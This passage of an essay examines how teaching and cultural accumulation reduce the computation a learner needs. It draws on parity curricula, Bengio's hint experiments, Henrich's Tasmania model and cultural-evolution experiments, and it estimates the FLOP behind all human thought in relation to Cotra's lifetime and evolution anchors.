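Parity functions show particularly well how much the order a teacher chooses can help. As with the box, a partly right guess does no better than a wrong one. Suppose there are again 40 switches, but now a hidden subset of them controls a lamp, which is on when an odd number of the switches in that subset are on. The learner sees switch settings, each with the lamp's state, and has to work out which switches matter. There are 2^40 possible rules, because each switch is either in the subset or not.

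Suppose the learner is right about all but one of the 40 switches. On random settings that switch is on half the time, and whenever it is on, the prediction is wrong. The learner therefore does no better than a coin toss, or than a rule that is wrong about every switch. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments in whatever direction reduces the error, but here almost no direction appears to help.

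A teacher can fix this by starting with settings in which most switches are off. A rule that is wrong about one switch then gives the right answer nearly every time, because that switch is seldom on, and the learner can detect small improvements. In the simplest version, the teacher turns on one switch at a time, and the learner knows the whole rule after 40 examples. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) proved that a curriculum of this kind, moving from biased settings to random ones, reduces the computation that a two-layer network needs. It also identified a class of functions for which a curriculum with a limited number of stages does not help.

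The other remedy is to teach the intermediate steps. The learner can go through the hidden switches one by one and keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even, which makes each step easy. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that networks can learn parity efficiently when their training includes these running results, but not when they see only the final answer. This training requires someone who knows which running results to supply.

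These results apply to learners that improve gradually. With error-free data, a student who knows linear algebra can treat about 42 random examples as equations and solve for the hidden switches in some tens of thousands of steps, without a curriculum. But the student very probably learned linear algebra from someone else, so an inherited general method can replace a teacher on problems that no teacher has seen.

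### Bengio's hypothesis

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thinks human brains face the same difficulty. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) assumes that a brain learns gradually because its connections change only slowly. Such a learner can reach a point where it makes no visible progress, even though much better solutions exist. Bengio calls this an effective local minimum. It may be a real dead end, or progress may just be too slow to notice.

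Bengio's evidence comes from artificial neural networks. Deep networks were hard to train, and adding layers sometimes made the results worse. Networks with different random starting points never arrived at the same solution. Networks that first trained each layer separately reached much better solutions, which the other networks did not seem to find by chance. Bengio thinks abstract concepts need many layers of processing, so he infers that they are the concepts a lone human is least likely to discover. Evolution could have built in some old concepts, such as face detection, but it has not had time to build in recent ones.

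Other people can help by giving hints. They cannot copy their synapses into a learner, since there are about 100 trillion of them and each only makes sense together with the others, but they can name what is in a scene they are both looking at. A child who tries to predict which word an adult will use has to develop some internal feature that goes with the word. Over many occasions, the child's concept comes to resemble the adult's. Sterelny gives an example from foraging, where different names for two similar plants are themselves a clue that there is a difference worth looking for.

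Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) tested the hypothesis in *Knowledge Matters*. They made pictures that each contained three shapes, built from small squares like the pieces in Tetris. The shapes varied in size and orientation, and the network had to say whether all three were of the same kind. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

The network had two parts. The lower part processed each of the 64 patches in a picture, and the upper part combined the results. In one version, the researchers first taught the lower part to identify the shape in each patch or mark the patch as empty. In the other, they trained a network with the same structure using only the final answer, "same" or "different", as feedback.

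With 80,000 training pictures, the network with hints got 0.01% of new pictures wrong and the one without hints got 12.4% wrong. Most standard methods did no better than guessing. Using a larger network and a long search for better settings, the researchers reduced the error without hints to 6.7%. With 40,000 pictures, the error was 3.1% with hints and 36% without. With 20,000, even the network with hints got 30.7% wrong, so hints did not make up for having too few examples.

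Each half of the problem was easy on its own. The lower part of the network learned the shapes in a single pass through 40,000 pictures. When the researchers gave a network the identity of each shape instead of the pictures, it soon learned the comparison perfectly. The hard part was discovering both halves at once from a single yes-or-no answer. The researchers also tried letting the network find useful features by itself before it saw any answers, but this failed.

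The hints gave the network more information, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they helped. The hints for one picture carry roughly 22 bits (where the shapes are and what they are), while the final answer carries one, so 40,000 pictures with hints supply about 900,000 bits. In another run, a network without hints trained on more than a million fresh pictures, and so received more than a million bits. Its error was 27.5%, compared with 3.1% for the network with hints. The two networks were not quite the same, so this comparison shows only rough sizes.

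Hints were also enough when given only at the start of training. One network had them for a single pass through the data, after which it still got 39% of new pictures wrong. It then trained on final answers alone, and within 18 passes it made no errors.

Later work disproved the stronger claim that a network could not solve the problem without hints. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved it without hints using a plain network with 98.5% fewer parameters. They used four newer techniques, including a better way to set the starting values and a better rule for the size of each adjustment. They also rebuilt the original network and found that it could learn the shapes slowly, making progress when trained for more than 1,000 passes.

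*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found a similar result on a two-shape version of the task. Networks that changed their internal features more during training needed to see fewer kinds of shape before they could handle new ones. How much a hint helps depends on the learner, and better learners need fewer hints.

This weakens the case for Bengio's hypothesis about people, since the brain may have better techniques than the networks of 2013, but it doesn't affect the point about savings. Ramapuram and Webb describe such techniques as knowledge that researchers have turned into reusable components. The network had no teacher, but the people who set it up had inherited several years of other people's results. Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder puzzle of the same sort. Standard networks got at most 87% of its pictures right on average, while a human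 expert got 99%. The researchers solved it with a new kind of network, which they designed using insights into the puzzle.

### Stone flakes and a video game

Experiments with people have to contend with everything that the volunteers already know, but they do compare ways of teaching directly. Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had more than 180 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint, as early humans did over two million years ago. The learners passed the skill along chains, each teaching the next, under one of five conditions:

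1. The learner saw only finished flakes and had to work out how to make them.
2. The learner watched somebody make flakes, but the two could not interact.
3. The teacher could adjust the learner's grip, slow down and offer a better view.
4. The teacher could also gesture.
5. The teacher could also talk.

Teaching improved the flakes, and talking improved them most. Watching gave no clear advantage over studying the finished flakes. This is surprising because most children succeeded at the hook task once they had seen somebody bend the wire, probably because the hook requires only one idea, which is visible as soon as somebody carries it out. A good flake depends on the angle of the stone's edge and on where and how hard the blow lands, and a beginner who watches doesn't know which of these to attend to. In terms of the 40 switches, the expert's movements contain the setting, but nobody has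 told the beginner which movements are the switches.

The study is good evidence that instruction speeds up the early stages of learning a skill. We can't tell from it how much computation instruction saves, because the learners had little time and those who only watched might have caught up with more practice.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis and colleagues (2017) studied how people learn old video games that AI systems of the time needed hundreds of hours of play to master. People played reasonably well within minutes. In one of the games, Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and has to get inside it before freezing. Some volunteers read the instructions before they started, and others watched an expert play. Both groups did better at first than people who began with neither. Someone who has read about the igloo can start by working on the jumps, without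 first having to discover that the igloo matters.

The volunteers needed less experience than the AI systems, but probably not less computation. A brain at Cotra's rate performs about 9e17 FLOP in 15 minutes, and the game-playing networks were so small that they probably used less than that in their whole training. The experiment shows more directly that a page of text can replace some of a person's own trial and error. It doesn't show how well the volunteers would have done without a lifetime of earlier learning about ice, animals and houses.

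### What the learner still has to do

A message saves work only for somebody who can interpret it. In Bengio's account, the listener understands a word through concepts it already has. A person who knows what an igloo is can follow the short instruction "Build the igloo", but it would have meant nothing to the networks that played Frostbite in 2017. The computation a lesson requires therefore includes the computation that went into earlier lessons. The message about the switches can be as short as 40 bits partly because the learner already knows what a switch is, which way is on and that the bits come in order.

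Sterelny argues that a novice needs some prior understanding to learn from a demonstration. Manioc, a staple root in many places, contains compounds that release cyanide, and people remove them by scraping, grating, washing and waiting. A novice who watches has to pick out the details that matter, such as the size of the container, from those that don't, such as its shape or which hand does the grating. Without some understanding of food and water, the novice could not tell which details matter.

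Teaching also cannot replace practice. Sterelny distinguishes recipes, which a person can follow step by step, from skills, which a person must adapt to new situations. No two stones fracture in the same way, so a toolmaker cannot follow a fixed formula and has to learn partly by working the stone. Animal tracks overlap, break off and change with the ground, so even a tracker with the best teacher needs long experience of real tracks. Reading takes years to learn, even though the alphabet is short.

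The lifetime anchor counts this practice, but not the search that a teacher spares the learner. Learning a skill for 10,000 hours with a good teacher uses about 3.6e22 FLOP, but we can't infer from that figure how much computation the learner would need without the teacher.

Teachers can also be wrong. Experts who demonstrate a skill understand some of what they are doing, but Sterelny notes that their understanding is rarely complete and not always accurate. An error can leave a learner worse off than having no teacher, because it sends the learner to look in the wrong place. In a rough parallel from automated experiments, *Incorporating Expert Prior Knowledge into Experimental Design via Posterior Sampling* (2020) describes a search that begins where an expert expects the best result to be. If the expert is wrong, the search takes longer to reach the right answer than it would have with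 accurate advice. The observations usually outweigh the bad advice in the end, though extremely misleading advice remains a danger.

A learner does better if it doesn't take advice at face value. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), a system had 20 noisy measurements to locate two hidden sources. With good advice about where they were, it reached a rival system's final performance several measurements early. Bad advice didn't help, but it left the system's performance close to the rival's.

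A learner who is told the wrong setting for the 40 switches finds out at the first trial, because the box stays shut. Most of what people learn from others is harder to check. Someone who leaves the wood ash out of maize meal may eat it for months before pellagra appears, and someone who adds a useless ingredient may never discover that it does nothing.

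## How does a population reach solutions that no member could find alone?

A teacher can spare a learner a search only if others have already done it, and for many techniques no single person did the whole search. The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, hunted with bone-tipped arrows. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. It's hard to believe that one person invented the whole process from nothing.

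Researchers explain such techniques by a cycle of four steps:

1. People who learn to make arrows end up making them slightly differently, through mistakes, luck or experiment.
2. Learners look for the person whose arrows fly best and copy that person.
3. The copies keep most of what made those arrows good.
4. The next generation starts from the better arrow, so its own variations begin from there.

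A population has two advantages over a lone arrow-maker. Many people can try variations at once, and the work continues after any one of them dies. Neither advantage helps much unless people copy one another, because people who each start from scratch will all make beginners' arrows.

The cycle also works only if each improvement helps on its own. With the box of 40 switches, a half-right setting looks no better than a wrong one, so people couldn't tell which partial solutions to copy.

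### Keeping and inventing

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020) starts from the view that the accumulation of knowledge probably depends far more on how reliably people preserve it than on how efficiently they improve it. A population that knows more has more to rediscover when copying fails. Montrey and Shultz take this view from earlier models and don't try to prove it.

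Suppose, for illustration, that each generation passes on 90% of the techniques it inherited and adds 10 new ones. The total stops growing at 100 techniques, because the population then loses 10 per generation and invents 10. If people become twice as inventive, the total levels off at 200. If they instead invent at the original rate but pass on 99% of what they inherited, it levels off at 1,000.

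In this arithmetic, halving the losses has the same effect as doubling the inventions. Copying may still matter more in practice, because better teaching might plausibly cut losses from 10% to 1%, while it is hard to see how a population could become ten times as inventive.

Montrey and Shultz built a model to find out when natural selection would favour accurate copying. It treats a technique as a set of quantities, such as a spear's length, thickness and balance, and everyone starts with a hunch about each one. In one worked case, each hunch is wrong by half the possible range. A person who learns alone does best to make about 23 trials per quantity, which improves the spear from 50% to 83% of the ideal. After that, the gain from another trial is too small to justify making it.

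Someone who learns by looking at other people's spears has to guess what the makers were aiming at, and mixes that guess with the original hunch. Some of the improvement is lost each time, so the technique never gets much better. But someone who copies the maker's exact values keeps the full 83% and can build on it.

Invention also affects how useful accurate copying is. Accurate copying takes extra resources, perhaps because it needs more brain tissue, and it helps most when there is plenty worth copying. The conditions that most favour it involve three times as many individual trials as those that most favour loose copying. Accurate copying also does better when techniques are complex and problems are hard. If few species meet all these conditions, that could explain why many animals learn from each other but hardly any accumulate culture.

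### The best copy out of N

Henrich's model gives a formula for when a population gains skill and when it loses it. Everybody in the model tries to copy the most skilled person. Nearly all of them fall short, but they fall short by different amounts, and now and then somebody gets lucky and does better than the person they copied. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

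N is the number of learners who can compare and copy one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss, α, is how far a typical copy falls below the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The spread, β, measures how much the copies differ. The copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and 0.577 is a constant from that distribution. The second term is how far the best of N copies is above a typical one.

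The population therefore improves if the best new copy is, on average, better than the original. We can compare two population sizes using β = 1, a hard skill with α = 8 and an easier one with α = 5. With 4,000 learners, the change for the hard skill is −8 + 0.577 + 8.294 = +0.87.

| | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Hard skill (α = 8) | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| Easier skill (α = 5) | +3.87 | +2.48 |

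With these numbers, about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the master of the hard skill. A population of 4,000 will usually contain at least one such person. A population of 1,000 will have none in about seven generations out of ten, and then the next generation has to copy someone less skilled than the master. The easier skill keeps improving in both populations, because about one learner in 150 surpasses its master.

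A population needs about 1,670 learners to hold the hard skill steady and about 83 to hold the easier one. Population size therefore strongly affects which skills a population can keep, but it only weakly affects how fast they improve. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 adds only 2.3 to the change in average skill per generation, and adding another 2.3 requires growing to 100,000.

The formula also implies that some copying errors help a population improve. An error everyone shares, such as making the barbs too shallow, lowers skill, but errors that differ from person to person raise it because they give the next generation more to choose from. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and skill would not change.

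People often learn from their parents instead of from the best person available. Henrich added this to the model and found that it slows the gains and losses but doesn't move the threshold between them. If people copy the best person only a quarter of the time, both happen at a quarter of the speed.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanian technology was so simple. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any people known at the time. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn-bark canoes.

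The Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their technology after the separation. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Then bone tools disappear. They probably served to make warm clothing, which the Tasmanians no longer had either, though the island is cold. Their stone tools got slightly better over the same period. This is the pattern in the table, with hard skills declining while easier ones improve. (Henrich puts N at around 1,000, from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, because children weren't yet models and men and women did different work.)

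One objection is that the Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons. Grease on the skin may have kept out the cold and wet better than clothing did, and hunting seals may have been a better use of time than fishing. Henrich replies by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, where the climate is similar or harsher. People there used both grease and sewn clothing, and they hunted seals and also caught fish with nets, lines and barbed spears. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians had contact with larger groups to the north.

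The best-known example of a population losing a skill is the loss of fishing in Tasmania, but it is disputed. Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders later refused fish with disgust. However, one archaeologist has argued that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never fished as if they had stopped.

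Another of his comparisons fits the model, but climate may partly explain it. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two isolated islands off northern Australia, tie with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 groups of foragers. They live in the tropics, where foragers on average have simpler tools than in temperate places.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that everybody copies the best person, which requires learners to be able to identify and reach that person. If each learner can compare only 50 people, and nothing passes between groups, then N is 50 however many people live on the island. Even the easier skill would then decline by about 0.5 per generation, according to the formula.

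Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, argue more generally against explaining ancient technology by population size. The evidence from Tasmania can't settle the question, because it is a single case and the climate also changed over the thousands of years that the decline lasted. The formula may still follow from its assumptions even if it doesn't describe what happened in Tasmania.

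### Brains that need filling

Henrich's model takes the human brain as given. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) lets brains evolve as well. Its simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or 5–6 million years of human evolution.

In the simulation, an individual's risk of dying before reproducing rises with the square of its brain size. Without any knowledge, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25% risk, and one with a brain of size 100 is certain to die. Knowledge lowers the risk, but brain size limits how much an individual can know. In the environments that reward knowledge most, filling a brain of size 50 cuts the risk to about 3%.

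An individual can learn alone, which depends on the size of its brain and how good it is at working things out. It can also learn from someone else, and then the amount it learns depends on how much that person knows and how much is lost in copying. A big brain is therefore a burden for a social learner when the group knows little.

Muthukrishna and colleagues count a group's knowledge as cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of learning that much alone. Suppose lone learners with brains of size 50 typically acquire 25 units of knowledge, with a standard deviation of 5. A group whose members average 41 units would qualify. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but "could not have found it alone" needs some cut-off to have an exact meaning.

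Few simulated species crossed it. Those that did tended to meet four conditions:

- Copying was very accurate. When the simulation began with social learners, more than about 85% of the knowledge had to survive each copying. When it began with lone learners, which is more realistic, the figure was close to 100%.
- Individuals were good at learning alone, but not too good. Somebody had to produce the first knowledge worth copying, but very able lone learners had little reason to copy.
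- The environment rewarded knowledge enough to pay for big brains.
- Reproduction was fairly even. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, groups lost their variety, became stuck with lone learning and often died out.

Once a species crossed the line, the process fed itself. More knowledge supported larger groups and bigger brains, which could hold more knowledge still.

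The simulated species resemble real ones in some ways. Among those that relied on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. I am wary of reading much into this, since the simulation assumes that knowledge lets a group grow, which produces part of the correlation.

In the model, the same brain can hold 25 units or 41, though it takes the same resources to build and performs the same number of operations either way. This matters for the lifetime anchor because what an individual ends up knowing depends on the group as well as on its own computation.

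### Twelve generations of sorting

Experiments can speed the process up by making each generation last a few minutes. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues had 3,450 people solve a sorting problem online. Each person saw six images with a hidden order and could pick any two to compare. If the two were in the wrong order, they swapped places. People who needed fewer comparisons scored higher, up to a maximum of 1.

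The researchers arranged people into 20 populations of 12 generations each, with 15 people per generation. The first generation worked alone. Everyone in later generations chose up to three people to learn from, out of a sample of eight from the previous generation. They could see those eight people's scores in ten of the populations but not in the other ten.

People who worked alone scored 0.33 on average. By the last four generations, the average was 0.43 in the populations that chose without seeing scores and 0.51 in those that could see them.

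Two methods account for most of this. In selection sort, a person compares the first position with each of the others, then the second with each one after it, and so on. This always works and always takes 15 comparisons. In gnome sort, the person compares neighbours. When two images swap, the person follows the moved image back until it stops swapping, then returns to where they left off. This can take as few as five comparisons, but the person has to remember their place and use the result of each comparison to choose the next.

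Gnome sort was better than selection sort but harder to pass on. When scores were hidden, selection sort became dominant in nine out of ten populations. When scores were visible, gnome sort became dominant in eight out of ten, and more than half the people in the last two generations used it. Of the people who learned from a high scorer, 65% failed to become one, but so many learners chose high scorers that the method survived. Henrich's formula describes the same balance between poor copying and learners' selection of whom to copy.

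To test whether a lone learner with more time would do just as well, the researchers also gave some people 52 trials on their own, equivalent to four generations of practice. These people did worse than those who could choose whom to copy, but better than those who copied people picked without regard to skill.

The experiment doesn't show a population finding something no member could find. Of the 150 people in the first generation, 20 used gnome sort without help. *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task* (Yang, Thompson and Kidd, 2025) reports that even children can find efficient methods for a similar problem, putting hidden cartoon bunnies in order of height. Thompson and colleagues tested the second step of the cycle, whether letting learners choose the best people to copy helps a population keep a rare good idea once someone has had it. Their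 evidence that it does is strong. They didn't vary population size, but *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that other experiments have found more accumulation in larger or partly connected groups, as the models predict.

### A wheel nobody needed to understand

None of the four steps requires anyone to know why an improvement works. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could improve a wheel without this knowledge. CNRS, the French national research organisation, says the wheel rolls down a sloping rail and has a movable weight on each of its four spokes. People moved the weights to try to make the wheel faster.

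Two things determine the wheel's speed. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is high. These can conflict, because sliding the top weight outwards raises the centre of mass but also makes the wheel harder to turn.

People worked in chains, each starting from what the previous person had achieved. Derex and colleagues measured understanding separately from performance by showing participants ten pairs of wheels and asking them to predict which wheel in each pair was faster. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and five in the centre of mass. The wheels got faster along the chain while understanding stayed the same, as the researchers had predicted in a registration made in advance.

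The experimenters also let some people pass on a theory of how the wheel worked. This didn't noticeably speed up improvement. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited one explored fewer arrangements, which affected what they came to understand. Inheriting an incomplete explanation can do the same harm as learning from a mistaken teacher.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that using a mouse at a screen is very different from making a bow and tracking an animal. It also notes that the participants had learned basic physics at school and could form ideas about the wheel, so they did not search blindly, though they may have lacked a correct theory.

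Other tasks seem to need more thought. In one experiment, beginners could plan and build a basket without having seen it done, and *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes much of their success to reasoning about cause and effect. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* raises the problem of changing conditions. Someone who has copied a technique without knowing why it works may not know how to adjust it when the usual material runs out.

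The wheel is also easy to improve without understanding it, because there are only four weights to move, a trial is quick, and the result is a single number. A manioc recipe is harder to improve this way, because a bad change may poison people slowly. The experiment is good evidence that a technique can improve without a correct theory behind it, but it can't show how often this happened in history.

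### What is the population computing?

The cycle is a search spread over many brains. The comparison with computation is exact in Henrich's model, because the model is an algorithm. Engineers use nearly the same algorithm, called an evolution strategy, to improve designs they can test but can't work out on paper. They make N altered copies of a design, test them all, keep the best and repeat the process with that one.

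*Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) shows that a chain of generations can accumulate information by a form of distributed Bayesian inference. Each learner updates a belief using new evidence, as probability theory requires, and the final belief reflects more evidence than any one of them saw.

This way of searching is wasteful. In the hard-skill example, 4,000 people learn the skill and the next generation copies one of them. If each learner spends 1,000 hours on it, together they use about 1.4e25 FLOP at Cotra's rate, or 14 of the lifetimes that the anchor counts, for one small improvement. Much of the work is also redundant. In the sorting experiment, twenty people found gnome sort separately. Henrich thinks people in a small population may invent the same thing over and over, and lose it each time because too few others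 can copy it well.

The comparison fits real populations less closely. *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation* (Gabora, 2013) contrasts culture with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection by generating many solutions at random and keeping the ones that work. People generate few solutions and choose them by analysis or association. Someone who wants a straighter arrow, for example, doesn't test materials at random. People may also see the whole problem differently and abandon the old design, a shift that small random changes would rarely produce.

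There is also no single score that everyone is trying to raise. An arrow-maker may care about range, effort and custom, and learners often have to judge skill by reputation. An engineer can count the operations an evolution strategy uses, but nobody can say what share of a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s goes into trying a new way to straighten wood when the person is also keeping warm and talking to a neighbour.

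## How much computation went into what one person inherits?

The sums below multiply people by years and count all the operations their brains performed, because nobody can say how many of those operations go into improving an arrow. They use Cotra's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, at which one brain performs about 3.2e22 FLOP in a year. The sums are illustrative, and because several of the inputs are assumptions, the results are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

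The rate is uncertain too. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. One method in his full report, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives a range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. A different rate would change the lifetime figure and the figure for all of humanity by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not depend on it.

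### Teachers and parents

Suppose a child spends 13 years at school, for 1,000 hours a year, in classes of 25. Each pupil's share of the teachers' time is 13,000 / 25 = 520 hours, or about 2e21 FLOP. This is 0.2% of the 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime. Marking and preparation might double each pupil's share.

Parents contribute more. Four hours of attention a day for 18 years comes to about 26,000 hours, or 1e23 FLOP, which is roughly 10% of a lifetime's computation. This is probably an overestimate, because a parent may also be cooking or looking after three children at once, but it leaves out grandparents and neighbours.

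If the lifetime anchor left out only the time of the people who bring up a child, the omission would therefore matter little, because another 10% is negligible next to Cotra's thousandfold adjustment.

But teachers first had to learn what they teach. Somebody who teaches classes of 25 for 30 years provides 750 pupil-years of teaching, and each pupil uses 13 of them. If we assign the pupil 13/750 of the computation in the teacher's own upbringing, that share is 1.7e22 FLOP, about nine times as much as for the lessons. The teacher also had teachers, who had teachers of their own, and we have no obvious place to stop counting before the first humans.

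There are three ways to price everything that lies behind the lesson, and they answer different questions:

| Price | Question | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | How much computation did human brains perform on the way to today's culture? | 1e35 FLOP |
| Shared cost | How much is that for each person who benefits? | 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP |
| Rediscovery cost | What is the least computation that would produce the results again? | Unknown, but probably several OOM below the total |

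### Everyone who ever lived

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived 20 to 30 years on average, they lived 2.3 to 3.5 trillion years in total, and their brains performed 7e34 to 1.1e35 FLOP. That is roughly 1e35 FLOP, or 11 orders of magnitude more than one lifetime.

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the same quantity to judge whether a very advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate the entire mental history of humankind. Its estimate is 1e33 to 1e36 operations, assuming 100 billion people, 50 years each, and 1e14 to 1e17 operations per second for a brain. Those inputs actually multiply to between 1.5e34 and 1.5e37, so Bostrom seems to have lost a factor of ten or so. At 1e15 operations per second they give 1.5e35, which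 is slightly higher than the figure above because 50 years is a long average life for people of the past.

The number of births is disputed. There are no records for most of human history, so the Population Reference Bureau estimates how many people were alive at various dates and multiplies by an assumed birth rate. Until 1 AD, that rate is 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. When a population is hardly growing, births roughly equal deaths, so this rate implies that people lived for about 12 years on average. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) objects that no documented population has had such short lives for long. Assuming average lifespans of 24 years for farmers and 30 for foragers, it estimates 66 billion births, with a range of 54 to 83 billion.

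This makes less difference to the computation than one might expect. If people lived twice as long, half as many births would be enough to maintain the same population, and the same number of brains would be running in any given year. What matters is the number of life-years, and estimates of that differ by only about a factor of two:

- Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) counts 1.65 trillion, starting in 50,000 BC. This gives 5e34 FLOP.
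- Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, count 3.7 trillion, starting in 190,000 BC. This gives 1.2e35 FLOP.

The higher count is probably too high, because Fabiano and Clare combine the Bureau's births with much longer lifespans than the Bureau assumes. The Bureau counts many births because it assumes short lives. When Fabiano and Clare use the lifespans that the Bureau's figures imply, they get 2.5 trillion years of life. Dividing the Bureau's births by its birth rates gives about 2 trillion, or 6e34 FLOP. All of these round to 1e35 FLOP in a calculation this rough.

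### Three hundred years of worms

A total of 1e35 FLOP is about 6 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra derives that anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems perform per second.

The first animals with neurons probably appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 1e16 seconds. For most of that time nearly all animals were tiny, so Cotra takes the nematode, a small worm, as the typical ancestor. A well-studied species of nematode has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs 1e4 FLOP/s. With about 1e21 of them alive at any moment, the sum is

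1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 s = 1e41 FLOP

The worms perform 1e25 FLOP every second between them. At that rate they need only about 300 years to match all the thinking that humans have ever done. (Today's humans come close to keeping up. Seven billion brains perform 7e24 FLOP/s, but there have been that many people for only a moment of evolutionary time.)

Adding all of human culture to the evolution anchor would therefore raise it by about one part in a million. Even if omitting culture makes the lifetime anchor too low, that alone is no reason to go as high as the evolution anchor. Cotra is also much less sure of the 1e41 estimate than the simple multiplication suggests. She says she has spent the least time on this hypothesis, and estimates of the number of nematodes alone range from 1e20 to 1e22.

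### Dividing the bill

It is odd to attribute the whole total to one person, because billions of others benefit from the same work. For example, an author who spends 2,000 hours writing a textbook uses about 7e21 FLOP. If 10,000 students read it, each student's share is 7e17 FLOP, which is what the student's own brain uses in about 12 minutes of thinking.

If we divide the computation behind all of culture in the same way, each person's share depends on who counts as a beneficiary. If everyone who ever lived counts, the share is 1e35 FLOP divided by 117 billion people, which is a little under 1e24 FLOP each, or about one lifetime. The result would be about one lifetime even if people had never discovered anything, because dividing all human thinking by the number of people who ever lived gives the average amount that one person thinks.

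Dividing the total among the 8 billion people alive today gives about 1.2e25 FLOP each, or 12 lifetimes. This figure is more meaningful, since the living do benefit from work that the dead can no longer use, but it is a poor measure of how much anyone inherits. On Fabiano and Clare's count, people had lived 2.3 trillion years by 1200, when the world population was about 450 million. That comes to about 160 lifetimes per person, compared with about 15 today on the same count. A medieval peasant clearly did not inherit ten times as much knowledge as a modern schoolchild. The share has fallen because the total is now divided among more people.

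People also don't all inherit the same things. A few thousand Cuna shared what their ancestors had worked out about the forest in Darien, while billions of people share arithmetic. Dividing all the computation by 8 billion understates how much went into the forest knowledge per person who had it, and assigns a share of it to everyone else, who never received it.

Dividing past computation among everyone who inherits its results is useful for questions about fairness or accounting, such as how much of it to assign to each living person. It doesn't show how much computation a developer needs to buy, because the discoveries in a book take the same amount of work whether one person reads it or ten thousand do.

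### Research and coffee

The total covers every second of every life, and most of those seconds produced nothing that anyone inherits. A much narrower count includes only the hours people have spent on research.

Suppose people have done 150 million researcher-years of work, equivalent to five million people doing research full-time for 30 years. This number is an assumption, not a census count. At 2,000 hours, a researcher-year takes about 7e21 FLOP, so all of them together take about 1e30 FLOP. That is as much computation as a million lifetimes, but only a hundred-thousandth of the total computation.

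The assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, though probably not because of overlooked researchers from the distant past. Eukaryote Writes Blog repeats a claim by the Future of Life Institute that 90% of all the people who ever had a PhD are alive now. The claim is second-hand, and plenty of research was done by people without PhDs, but if it is roughly right, most of the researchers in the count worked in recent decades.

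For comparison, Fabiano and Clare estimate that people have spent 3 billion years drinking coffee. At 1e15 FLOP/s that is about 1e32 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the research. (No doubt some of the research took place over coffee.)

The narrow count is a reasonable estimate of the computation behind modern science, including its failed experiments and rejected papers. It is too low for culture because it leaves out the people who worked out how to make manioc safe to eat, everyone who helped shape a language, and the parents and farmers whose work made it possible for anyone to study physics.

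### Doing it again

Suppose every book and memory disappeared, but people kept their brains and had enough to eat. The rediscovery computation is the least computation that would recover what they had lost. Like Bennett's logical depth, it excludes failed attempts, and nobody can calculate it directly.

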